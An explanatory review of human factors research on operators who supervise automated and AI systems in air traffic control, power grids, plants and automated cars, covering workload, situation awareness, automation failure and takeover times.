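# Human operators working with AI in safety-critical, time-critical systems: workload and responsibility

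## What operators do when AI advises or runs a time-critical system

Air traffic controllers, pilots, power-grid dispatchers and remote assistants for driverless cars share their work with automated systems, which increasingly use AI. In this field, an operator is the person on duty who supervises such a system, directs it or responds to its requests while it runs. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have examined the operator's job since the 1940s. Lawyers and philosophers began studying it later, mostly to ask who is responsible when the person and the machine together fail to prevent harm.

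*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the course on which NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company, trains new controllers. Students must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart laterally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. A controller might see two airliners flying towards each other, the lower one starting a climb that will take it through the other's level. If each flies at 480 knots, the gap between them shrinks by 16 nautical miles a minute. If they are 30 miles apart, the controller has about 94 seconds before the gap reaches 5. In that time the controller must notice the conflict, choose an instruction, speak it and hear the pilot repeat it, and the aircraft, which is slow to respond, must carry it out.

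Air traffic control is safety-critical because its failure can kill people. This task is also time-critical, meaning that a correct decision that comes too late counts as a failure. A radiotherapy plan is safety-critical, but a physicist can usually check it overnight, and a bid in an online auction is time-critical without being safety-critical. When a task is both, the operator cannot take longer over a decision to make it more accurate. NATS teaches its students to create slack beforehand by arranging traffic so that the aircraft will stay apart even if the controller gives no further instruction. In the example, the climb has already used up that slack.

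### Four working arrangements

AI can enter this scene in several ways, and they differ in who has the last word.

In some systems, the AI only advises the operator. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) uses a definition of advising from the psychology of teams, as expert support from a member who has no authority over the one receiving it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital tool that highlights suspect regions on a head scan and attaches a probability of bleeding, while the radiologist or emergency doctor decides what to do. The recommendation tool SMART also advises, and it now covers all 22 en route air traffic centres in the United States (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*).

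Under management by consent, the AI prepares an action and carries it out only after the operator approves. In the radar scene, software would work out a new heading for the climbing aircraft and transmit it when the controller pressed a key. SESAR JU's *A.3. Automation roadmap*, a plan from Europe's air traffic research partnership, includes a similar arrangement, in which the automation does all the calculation behind a decision and the human has the final say.

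Under management by exception, the AI acts unless the operator stops it. At level 3 of the SESAR roadmap, the controller chooses which aircraft the automation will guide, watches the result, and overrides any decision that doesn't account for an operational fact the system lacks. Engineers use the term "supervisory control" for the general pattern of setting goals, monitoring, and intervening when needed.

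Finally, the AI may run on its own and call the operator when it is uncertain. At level 4 of the roadmap, the system works autonomously under human supervision until it detects that it may be about to leave the conditions its designers allowed for. It then suggests moving back to level 3 or lower. Robotaxis that ask remote staff about a blocked road work similarly. People often call this management by exception too, since the operator deals only with unusual cases. But the work can be quite different from continuous monitoring, because an operator who answers a call may not know how the problem began.

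These arrangements differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. If the AI only advises, nothing changes, and if it needs consent, it keeps waiting. An AI working by exception goes ahead unless the operator intervenes. An AI that has called for help and received no answer needs a fallback, and an airliner in flight cannot simply stop. Hughes and Habli sorted 53 experimental papers on "human-AI teams" into five types of team, and they question whether a finding about one type transfers to another. Similarly, an experiment on people who receive advice is weak evidence about people who hold a veto.

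### Four stages of a task

The arrangements describe authority, but not how much of the work the machine does before anyone exercises that authority. The standard description of this is *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens. The paper splits a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and a designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For choosing an action, it uses an older ten-level scale. At level 5 (consent) the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 (exception) it allows the human a limited time to veto.

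In the example of the two airliners, radar gathers the positions, and a conflict-detection tool projects both paths forward and finds that they come too close. The controller chooses an instruction and gives it by voice to the pilot, who carries it out. Carvell and colleagues likewise report that air traffic control tools predict flight paths and identify possible conflicts but don't suggest what to do. The planned next step is to extend the tools to the third stage, choosing an instruction. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* describes a future system for the Maastricht control centre, which handles high-altitude traffic over north-west Europe, that would show controllers conflict-free options as well as conflicts. Carvell and colleagues noted in January 2026 that ARGOS was still a prototype.

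Their own project has gone further, in simulation. They put two experimental AI agents through exercises from the NATS basic course. Instructors watched half-hour runs and graded them much as they would grade a student. One agent, Hawk, follows rules that its developers drew from interviews with controllers. The other, Falcon, uses an optimisation algorithm to search for safe, efficient routes. Both agents choose and issue instructions, which covers the third and fourth stages. The assessment leaves out radio communication and "human factors", two of the six competencies that human trainees must show. Human factors includes resilience after a mistake. The agents send their instructions straight to the simulator, so they can't be misheard.

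Dividing the work into stages also shows where an operator with full authority can still depend on a machine. The controller in the example makes every decision at the third stage. But if the conflict tool misses the climb at the second stage, and the controller has come to expect its warnings, the controller may not realize a decision is needed until it is too late.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Automating part of an operator's job also changes the rest of it, which a list of stages doesn't show. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She was writing mainly about chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from the flight deck. Researchers still base arguments on her five-page paper.

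A designer may regard operators as unreliable and therefore automate as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks that "the designer cannot think how to automate", which are essentially watching the automation and taking over when it fails. These tasks form an arbitrary collection, and often nobody has thought much about how to support the person who has to do them.

Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced process operator can move a plant smoothly to a new setting with very few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings back and forth. A former expert who has spent years monitoring may now perform like an inexperienced operator. Knowledge fades too, because people easily retrieve what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge suspected that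 the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never have had the chance to acquire. An operator who takes over needs to be more skilled and less busy than average, because something has probably gone wrong with the process.

The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge observed that manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must act within moments of an alarm has no time to do this and can decide only on minimal information.

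The operator's remaining task is monitoring, which is hard to sustain. Bainbridge cited Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, published in 1950, for the claim that it is impossible for even a highly motivated person to watch a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. "Impossible" is too strong, because Mackworth found that detections declined, not that they stopped. Designers therefore add an alarm, but someone must then notice if the alarm fails. Some plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. Plants use computers because they decide faster and weigh more factors than a person can, so the operator cannot check their decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. A good automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the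 disturbance is too large to contain.

Bainbridge concluded, as perhaps the final irony, that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Written procedures do not remove the need for this training, because they cannot cover every case. Bainbridge also thought it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the plant to provide intelligence.

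Bainbridge drew on a few older studies and a good deal of observation, and reported no new experiment. Bainbridge did not oppose automation, and wanted systems to shut themselves down where doing so was simple and cheap. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. For slower failures, well-practised manual responses can give operators time to think. Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them simulator practice if that idea seemed ridiculous.

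One of the remedies is hard to apply to modern AI. Bainbridge wrote that if operators have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. A controller could probably learn to follow Hawk, whose rules came from controllers. Falcon generates its proposals by numerical search, so a controller can accept or reject a route but has no chain of reasons to retrace.

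Hendrickx, in *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, contrasts two kinds of automation. In the human-centred kind, end users help develop tools that speed up a person's decisions. In the technology-centred kind, operators monitor a highly automated process that nobody designed around their needs, which closely resembles the automated plant Bainbridge warned about. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that human factors engineering treats variation in how people work as a liability to control, even though its own favourite remedies, including training and procedures, would fail if people did not adapt them to circumstances.

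### Workload and situation awareness

Workload, a concept that runs through Bainbridge's argument, now has a standard definition as the share of a person's limited mental capacity that the current tasks demand. It depends on the person as well as the task, so traffic that takes all of a trainee's attention may leave an experienced controller room to plan ahead. Help from a machine does not always reduce workload. Bainbridge mentions a study by A. R. Ephrath in which performance got worse with computer aid, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

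Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. An air traffic controller sees two aircraft and their altitudes on the radar screen, understands that one is climbing through the other's path, and anticipates that they will be too close in a minute and a half. An operator can read all the data on the screen correctly and still fail to anticipate a collision.

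Workload and situation awareness can vary independently. An air traffic controller handling a full sector by hand has a high workload but often knows the traffic well, because every instruction they give updates that knowledge. Someone monitoring a quiet automated plant has little to do and may have hardly any idea of its current state. When the alarm sounds, that person's workload jumps from almost nothing to the most they can handle, partly because they must work out what is happening.

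### A duty without the time to fulfil it

An operator in that position may still be "responsible", a word with several meanings. Role responsibility is the set of duties an organisation assigns to a person in advance. Causal responsibility is the degree to which the person's actions determined the outcome. Moral responsibility means that the person can fairly be praised or blamed, which usually requires both influence on the outcome and knowledge of the situation. Liability means being legally answerable for a harm.

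An organisation can assign responsibility to an operator in a job description, but it cannot assign the ability to intervene that way. Gaube and colleagues say that people can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise that action is needed and have the control to take it. They warn that poorly designed oversight gives people the responsibility "but not the agency" to prevent harm, and so creates an illusion of human control.

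The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 is a useful test case, though the equipment in question was switched by hand and not run by AI. The grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds and more than 50 million people lost power, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Voltage rose, generators disconnected, and their loss pushed the voltage higher. Staff can lower a grid's voltage by connecting shunt reactors, which are large coils. Investigators found that substantial reactor capacity was available but unused while the voltage climbed, Enlit World reported. Managing the reactors by hand caused a delay that was among the causes of the blackout, according to Digital Substation.

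The operator on duty who had the job of switching those reactors had role responsibility, but their causal responsibility is much less clear. Noticing the rise, diagnosing it, choosing a reactor and connecting it all take time. If these steps take longer than the grid had left, nothing the operator did then could have changed the result. In that case, the decisions that mattered were made earlier, such as the decision to leave the reactors on manual control. Bainbridge's rule was that failures this fast need an automatic response, and heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that the final investigation found that a lack of automation played a part.

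An operator's moral responsibility depends on what they could have known, and when. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators whose expert panel investigated the Iberian blackout, called it the first event of its kind, which makes it harder to say that someone on shift should have recognised it. An operator with ten minutes of clear warning would be in a different position from one with thirty seconds. Legal liability is a separate question, which a technical inquiry into causes does not settle. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid company, had a seat on the expert panel and denied any wrongdoing when the report came out, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*. In principle, a court could hold a company liable for such a failure without finding that anyone in its control room was to blame.

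## How workload affects performance, from overload to boredom

An operator who has enough time to act can still fail for lack of attention. Overload means the tasks demand more attention than the person has, and underload means they demand so little that the person's attention drifts. Textbooks often draw the relation between workload and performance as an upside-down U, with the best performance somewhere in the middle. The curve is called the Yerkes-Dodson law, after two psychologists who in 1908 studied how the strength of an electric shock affected how fast mice learned. That experiment was very different from control-room work, and the evidence that performance drops when workload is low is weaker than the curve suggests.

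### Overload

People hold the information they are using in working memory, and they lose some of it when more arrives than they can hold. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite an estimate that people can hold about four chunks when they have no chance to rehearse. A chunk is whatever a person has learned to treat as one thing. An experienced controller may hold two converging aircraft in mind as a single conflict, while a trainee has to remember two positions, two altitudes and a climb, which is already more than four chunks.

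Christopher Wickens proposed that two tasks interfere less when they use different senses than when they share one. An air traffic controller can listen to a pilot repeat an instruction while watching the radar, but cannot read a paragraph of text while watching it. Written advice from an AI system therefore adds to the load on the controller's vision, which is probably already the busiest sense.

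People under acute stress concentrate on whatever seems most urgent and stop taking in the rest, which psychologists call attentional tunnelling. An air traffic controller absorbed in keeping two aircraft apart may not see a third begin to descend at the edge of the screen. The controller still looks attentive, so colleagues see no reason to step in.

Conklin and colleagues consider a submarine fire control technician, who tracks nearby vessels and plans the use of weapons. In their scenario, the technician also monitors a cybersecurity display for a network of nearly a thousand devices, where software lists suspicious events with the reasons for flagging them. Evidence of an intruder appears in the same list as a notice about outdated printer firmware. The technician is busiest when the submarine is shallow, manoeuvring often and surrounded by other vessels. An intrusion would also do the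 most damage then, because the crew cannot surface to phone the shore and hand over the problem.

Operators can receive more alerts than they can handle. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by Vectra AI, which sells threat-detection software, in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, or one every 19 seconds. The teams could not deal with 67% of them and considered 83% to be false. Vectra has some interest in reporting large numbers, but hospitals have a similar problem. In the clinical research that Conklin and colleagues cite, between 85% and 99.4% of alarms were invalid. Staff learn which kinds of alert almost never matter and stop looking at them, which saves attention but means they miss the occasional real one.

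### Where the work goes when AI takes over a task

Automation can relieve an overloaded operator. *Impact of Automation* (Balfe and colleagues, 2015) compared several levels of automation in simulated rail signalling. Perceived workload fell as the automation did more, both in normal running and during disruptions, and people's performance varied least at the highest level of automation. For partly automated cars, however, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the findings as mixed, with some studies reporting about the same workload as in manual driving.

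Even when total workload falls, part of the work usually changes form. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), 24 people guided a swarm either by steering it directly or by giving commands to a robot that herded the others. The helper cut their average workload score from 11.87 to 9.66 on a 21-point scale, a large effect for this kind of experiment. But people still had to watch the swarm's shape and decide when to switch commands. The time limits were the same with and without the helper, so the researchers suspect that time pressure stayed about the same. In a time-critical job, reducing time pressure may matter more than reducing effort.

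AI saves an operator time only if checking its answers takes less time than the manual work it replaces. If an analyst takes time *h* to handle an alert by hand and time *c* to check the AI's answer, and has to redo a fraction *p* of the cases by hand, the average time per alert with AI is *c* + *ph*. This is less than *h* only if *c* is less than (1 − *p*)*h*. For example, if handling an alert takes six minutes, checking takes two, and one case in four needs redoing, the average falls to three and a half minutes. If checking takes five minutes, the average rises to six and a half, which is longer than working without the AI. This calculation leaves out the time the analyst needs to refocus after switching between cases.

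Checking can take a long time when the AI produces a lot to check. In *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) reviewed research from journalism, medicine, education, science and defence. They found people spending effort on interpreting opaque outputs, resolving contradictions between AI agents and choosing among too many plausible options. Detailed explanations are meant to make checking easier, but they can add to the reading. As the volume grows, people gradually start approving outputs without evaluating them. Much of the work in these fields is not time-critical. The review also describes the kinds of work that AI adds but does not measure how much.

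Cyber-defence analysts face an extreme form of overload. Conklin and colleagues describe AI systems that produce step-by-step written justifications for every anomaly, faster than anyone can read them. These justifications often don't reflect the computation behind the answer, so an analyst who reads one carefully may still not learn why the system flagged the event. Conklin and colleagues also cite a long-running study of analysts who used a language model in a live security centre. The model took over some of the reading and searching, but the analysts seldom used it for the final verdict. They mostly used it to make sense of events and gather context.

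In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) had 47 chemical engineering graduate students run a simulated formaldehyde plant in three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes each. About half of them had an AI assistant that diagnosed problems, brought up the relevant procedure and suggested exact control values. These students reacted sooner, recovered the plant faster, followed the correct procedure more accurately and reported a lower workload. Eye tracking showed that during a critical alarm they looked more at the AI's suggestion and less at the written procedure.

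The students with AI also scored lower on both measures of situation awareness, although the article's abstract reports an increase. They reacted faster, but had plant shutdowns, overheated reactors and other bad outcomes about as often as the students without AI. The researchers treated the AI's suggestions as the best available throughout, so nobody had to catch an AI mistake, which is when lower awareness would matter most. Experienced operators might also have learned less from the AI than these students did, or distrusted it more.

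### Measuring workload

Most of these experiments measured workload with a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center developed in the 1980s. According to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), nearly 10% of papers at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, used it in 2024. People rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they performed. The version in *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) includes the question "How mentally demanding was the task?"

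In the original procedure people also compare the six scales in pairs, 15 pairs in all, and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. Each scale's weight *w* is the number of times the person chose it, and with ratings *r* the overall score is

*W* = (*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₆*r*₆) / 15

Many researchers skip the comparisons and take a plain average, which can give a different score. Suppose a controller rates time pressure at 90 out of 100 and everything else at 30. The plain average is 40, but if the controller chose time pressure in all five of its comparisons, the weighted score is 50. Researchers also use different scales, such as seven points in one study and 21 in another, so scores from different experiments are rarely comparable.

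A bigger weakness for time-critical work is that people fill in the questionnaire afterwards. One score covers the whole period, so two minutes of overload in an otherwise calm hour can go unnoticed. People may also misremember how busy they were, or judge the work easier because it turned out well.

Researchers can measure spare capacity during work by giving people a secondary task, such as responding to tones. They treat poor performance on it as a sign that the main task has used up the person's attention. But the secondary task adds to the workload, and few managers would let researchers deliberately distract an operator in a real control room.

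Sensors can measure workload without interrupting the operator. Heart rate, sweating, eye movements and pupil size all change with mental effort, and in the laboratory a combination of such signals can classify workload with more than 90% accuracy, according to Conklin and colleagues. But these signals also change for other reasons. In the formaldehyde experiment, the students with AI had higher skin conductance, which usually indicates more arousal, but also a slower pulse and smaller pupils, which usually indicate less. The parasympathetic nervous system slows the heart when it becomes more active, so the explanation Abbas and colleagues suggested for the slower pulse, that this system had become less active, cannot be right as stated. The smaller pupils might also reflect the brightness of the part of the screen where the students were looking. A researcher who had recorded only skin conductance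 or only pulse might have concluded that the AI made the job more stressful or calmer, respectively.

Conklin and colleagues propose estimating workload from the situation rather than from measurements of the operator's body. A submarine already records how many vessels it is tracking and how often it manoeuvres. Under their provisional rules, more than 15 tracked vessels, or three or more manoeuvres within an hour, would count as high workload, and the software would then hold back its least important alerts. Conklin and colleagues present the idea as a hypothesis, and nobody has yet shown that these signals predict how well people review alerts. The rules would also give the same estimate for an expert and a beginner.

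Workload measures can also overlap with measures of situation awareness. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), Wang, Xing and colleagues at Cranfield University had 18 people supervise a simulated driverless car or drone while up to three other vehicles converged on it. After each trial, participants filled in the NASA-TLX and a situation awareness questionnaire, which asked how demanding the situation was, how much attention they had available and how well they understood what was happening. Reported workload rose with the reported demands of the situation in all six test conditions, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match.

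The two questionnaires agree partly because the same person uses both, at the same moment, to rate how demanding the task was. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of ratings by licensed control-room operators, in which the awareness questions about demand and attention measured much the same thing as the NASA-TLX. Only the questions about understanding measured something distinct. In the Cranfield experiment, people supervising drones reported a higher workload and a poorer understanding than people supervising cars. The drone scenario was also more complicated, with 14 possible sources of danger on three levels instead of eight on one, which could have caused both effects. When participants received warnings through a vibrating vest, their overall awareness rose with no detectable change in workload.

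### Underload

Researchers have several explanations for why people perform badly when they have little to do. Vigilance, the ability to stay alert for rare events, declines over time, as Mackworth found in the 1940s. People's minds also wander to more interesting things. Some psychologists argue that a person's attentional capacity shrinks to fit an undemanding task, an idea called malleable attentional resource theory. On that view, bored operators are worse off than rested ones because they have less attention available when an alarm sounds.

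In a well-known example from 2009, the crew of a Northwest Airlines flight lost track of where they were and overshot their destination by 150 miles. Hart (2010) cites the case in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and then describes an experiment designed to be boring.

Thirty people each supervised four simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. Software planned the routes and tracked the targets, while the operator created search tasks, identified what the vehicles found and approved the use of weapons. The vehicles took almost an hour to cross the map, and only four targets became visible, one each hour. Three participants at a time sat in a mock command centre with food, magazines, their phones and the internet.

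The four-hour mission required participants to work for 1.87% of the time, or about four and a half minutes, but they worked for 11.4% of it, or about 27 minutes. Hart had divided them into groups that received a prompt to revise the plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. All three groups ended up about equally busy because people made extra work for themselves, searching areas that nobody had asked them to search and revising plans that did not need it. Hart concluded that people want at least a moderate workload. The participants could also win a $250 gift card for the best performance, which may explain some of the extra work.

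Video recordings showed participants fully attending to the task 34% of the time, doing something else while watching the screen for 22%, and not attending at all for 44%. Full attention declined over the first hours and then levelled off. Hart compared their performance with that of people in an earlier ten-minute experiment, which aimed to keep operators busy 70% of the time, and found that the bored participants did both better and worse. People who interacted more with the system found and destroyed targets faster but were worse at tracking them, apparently because they kept disturbing software that tracked well on its own.

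The thesis contains one apparent sign of shrinking attention. The more of their time people spent on required tasks, the more slowly they responded to prompts, even though nobody was anywhere near overload. Hart explained this with the theory of malleable resources, but the cause may be simpler. The measure of required work includes how long a person takes on each task, so slow workers would score higher on it and would probably respond slowly too.

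Hart's result weakens the claim that boredom always harms performance, but does not refute the upside-down U. Individual scores varied widely, and because all the groups were about equally busy, the experiment could not compare one low workload with another. More importantly, Hart spaced out the targets to keep the workload low throughout, so no participant went from three hours of near-idleness to an emergency where the software failed and everything needed attention at once. An operator who can keep a quiet mission going while reading email may still do badly in that situation, depending partly on how long they need to take over.

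### More automation and worse failures

Researchers have studied that situation by automating a task to different degrees and then switching the automation off. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted the degree of automation as higher if it extended to a later stage of the task, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information, or if it did more of the work within a stage.

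For each experiment they calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, and then averaged the results. Tau is 1 if a measure such as performance rises with every increase in automation, −1 if it falls with every increase, and around 0 if there is no consistent relation.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
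| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that operators report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better performance in normal conditions and worse performance after a failure. Wickens named this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, illustrate it with software that helps surgeons navigate during an operation. More automated software should make the surgeon faster and more accurate when it works correctly, but do more harm when it makes a mistake. NASA says in training material for its engineers that the harm is greatest the first time the automation fails.

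The workload result is less reliable than the average suggests. In six experiments, operators reported less workload with more automation, in four there was no relation, and in two reported workload increased strongly. Results on secondary tasks were also mixed. With more automation, people did better on the secondary task in three of the eight experiments that used one, and no differently in the other five.

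Onnasch and colleagues thought that the harm was greatest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. A person who only approves actions doesn't have to keep thinking about the state of the system, as someone choosing them does. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average tau was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure, but only two of the six measured performance after a failure. The idea is plausible and agrees with Bainbridge's view of how people learn a process, but two experiments are too little evidence to base a control room's design on.

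The meta-analysis also did not support the common advice to choose a medium degree of automation. Each increase in automation seemed to add some risk, with no threshold below which it brought only benefits. Onnasch and colleagues could only compare rankings because few of the original articles reported effect sizes, and the participants were students in all but four of the experiments.

### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

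Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that these findings applied to professionals doing complicated work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), they tested licensed crews carrying out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. A computer system guided the crews through the procedures, and the researchers compared manual work with three degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Workload did not fall, and the crews handled failures no worse.

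Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) had presented the experiment, with three others from the same research programme, in a talk titled *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. In one, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, while operators unfamiliar with it helped when something failed. Experts searched the records for moments when the operators had lost track of what the plant was doing and picked out 17 probable cases. The researchers examined these and concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. In another experiment, automated procedures made normal work more efficient but did not affect how well participants handled failures, their awareness or their workload. The participants were mostly engineers working alone, so this experiment is weaker evidence about professional crews.

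Jamieson and Skraaning also questioned whether "degree of automation" has a definite meaning in a real plant. They tried to rank six realistic scenarios by how many automatic devices were active and for how long, and found that they could justify almost any ranking depending on the formula. In a laboratory task, an experimenter can raise the degree of automation without changing anything else, but in a power plant the tasks change too. In a published reply to a colleague, they argued more broadly that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so data from one cannot reliably predict performance in the other.

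Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied to the 2019 article with five objections. The most serious was that the automation in the experiment never failed. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the computer system guiding the crew kept working. One would expect a better aid to help people deal with a broken valve. To test the lumberjack effect, the experiment would have needed the system to suggest a wrong step or shut down.

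They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, which tested whether operators knew how important various plant readings were at a given moment. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning had defended the measure in their talk by pointing out that it had responded to scenario changes in the simulator and had worked well in another experiment. Those results show that it measures something, but not necessarily what an operator needs to know when a failure begins.

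Wickens and colleagues noted that the experiment did not measure normal performance, so it could not show whether there was a trade-off between performance in normal and failure conditions. With eight crews in each condition, it might also have been too small to detect a decline in failure performance. The concern about sample size does not apply to the rise in awareness, which the researchers did detect, though only just (*p* = 0.05). The crews' own ratings of whether they had lost touch with the process did fit the lumberjack effect, and Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had given these ratings too little weight.

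These objections make the 2019 experiment poor evidence against the lumberjack effect, but they do not provide the missing evidence for it. Jamieson and Skraaning listed five experiments, including two of their own, that had measured situation awareness in professionals or military personnel. Four found that automation had no effect on situation awareness, and one found that automation improved it. Wickens and colleagues themselves say it is an open question whether the lumberjack effect holds in complex, real workplaces.

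The two sides have since argued about what counts as a failure of automation. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson used three aviation safety events to argue that researchers can define the term too narrowly. Pilots and plant operators do face failures that are less clear-cut than a system switching itself off, but a designer still has to know which kind of failure an experiment tested. For example, a crew with automated procedures may handle a stuck valve as well as any other crew but still follow an instruction to open the wrong valve.

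## How long a person needs to take over from AI

In a takeover, the operator takes control of a running system because the automation has failed or reached a situation it cannot handle. Whether the takeover succeeds depends on how long the operator needs and how much time is left to respond to the hazard. Researchers call this available time the time budget. Most measurements come from cars, because it is much easier to put ordinary drivers in a simulator than pilots or grid dispatchers.

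The operator first has to notice that something needs attention. They then reorient, for example by putting down a phone and looking at the road, work out what is happening, choose a response and act. After that they wait for the action to take effect. The takeover is in time if

*notice + reorient + understand + choose + act + effect ≤ time budget*

Some steps overlap, because a driver can reach for the wheel while still working out what is wrong. Adding up separately measured times therefore gives a total slightly longer than the actual takeover time.

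Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h detects a stationary lorry 194 metres ahead and alerts the driver to take over. The car covers 27.8 metres a second, so the time budget is 7 seconds. Hard braking, at 7 metres per second squared, stops the car in 55 metres, a distance it would cover in 2 seconds at 100 km/h. The driver has 5 of those 7 seconds in which to start braking. Airliners respond more slowly than cars, so more of the time budget is spent waiting for the aircraft to respond.

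Operators who have left a task to automation often lack the up-to-date picture that Bainbridge thought they would need. Human factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. *When Context Dominates* (2026), a study of drivers' readiness to take over, describes it as reduced engagement that lowers awareness and makes responses slower and less effective when the person has to resume control. The problem mainly delays understanding, unlike the loss of vigilance over a long watch, which mainly delays noticing.

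### Measured takeover times

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of results. It combines 129 experiments with 4,556 participants and 520 mean takeover times, one for each experimental condition. Takeover time was measured from the request to take over, or from the start of the hazard if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The overall mean was 2.72 seconds, and the means for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

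Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, which gives better evidence of cause and effect.

| Comparison | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Looking at something else, hands free | +0.29 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, rather than alert | +1.19 s |
| Longer time budget, rather than shorter | +1.35 s |
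| Request by sound or vibration, rather than by sight alone | −1.41 s |
| Second takeover, rather than first | −1.00 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for the type of request each come from five or fewer experiments. The effect of a handheld device is better supported. It suggests that much of the delay is physical, because moving the arms back to the wheel can take longer than perceiving and processing the request. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, even in experiments that compared people in their twenties with people around 70.

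The effect of heavier traffic is less certain. Zhang and colleagues found, again from only a few experiments, that drivers took about half a second longer to take over with other traffic around. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, instead associates higher traffic volumes with shorter takeover times. Traffic gives the driver more to look at, but it can also make the situation more urgent.

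People also take longer when they are not rushed. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues included, the car counted down 60 seconds to the end of automated driving, and drivers took over after 19.8 seconds on average. They presumably did not need all of that time. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 people in a simulator to take over when nothing was wrong, after either reading a newspaper or monitoring the car. Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* reports that their times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Those who had been reading were slower and varied more.

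Average takeover times hide slow individuals. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) trained a prediction model on Zhang and colleagues' data, in which only one condition, the 60-second countdown, had a mean above 8.7 seconds. The paper excluded that condition as an outlier. The averages also leave out participants who never responded, which makes people look faster than they are.

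Nearly all of these experiments took place in simulators, where nobody can get hurt and people may feel less need to hurry. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites records of 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, with an average time of 1.14 seconds. The drivers were test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so this average is probably a poor guide to how quickly someone reading a newspaper would take over.

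### From the first touch to stable control

Researchers measure takeover time to different endpoints. Liang and colleagues distinguish physical readiness, when the driver's hands are back on the wheel, from the first deliberate input, which experimenters often define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. They prefer the deliberate input because returning the hands to the wheel is largely a reflex and takes about the same time in easy and difficult situations. But a frightened driver can brake hard before understanding the situation, and Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which people under time pressure responded quickly but dangerously.

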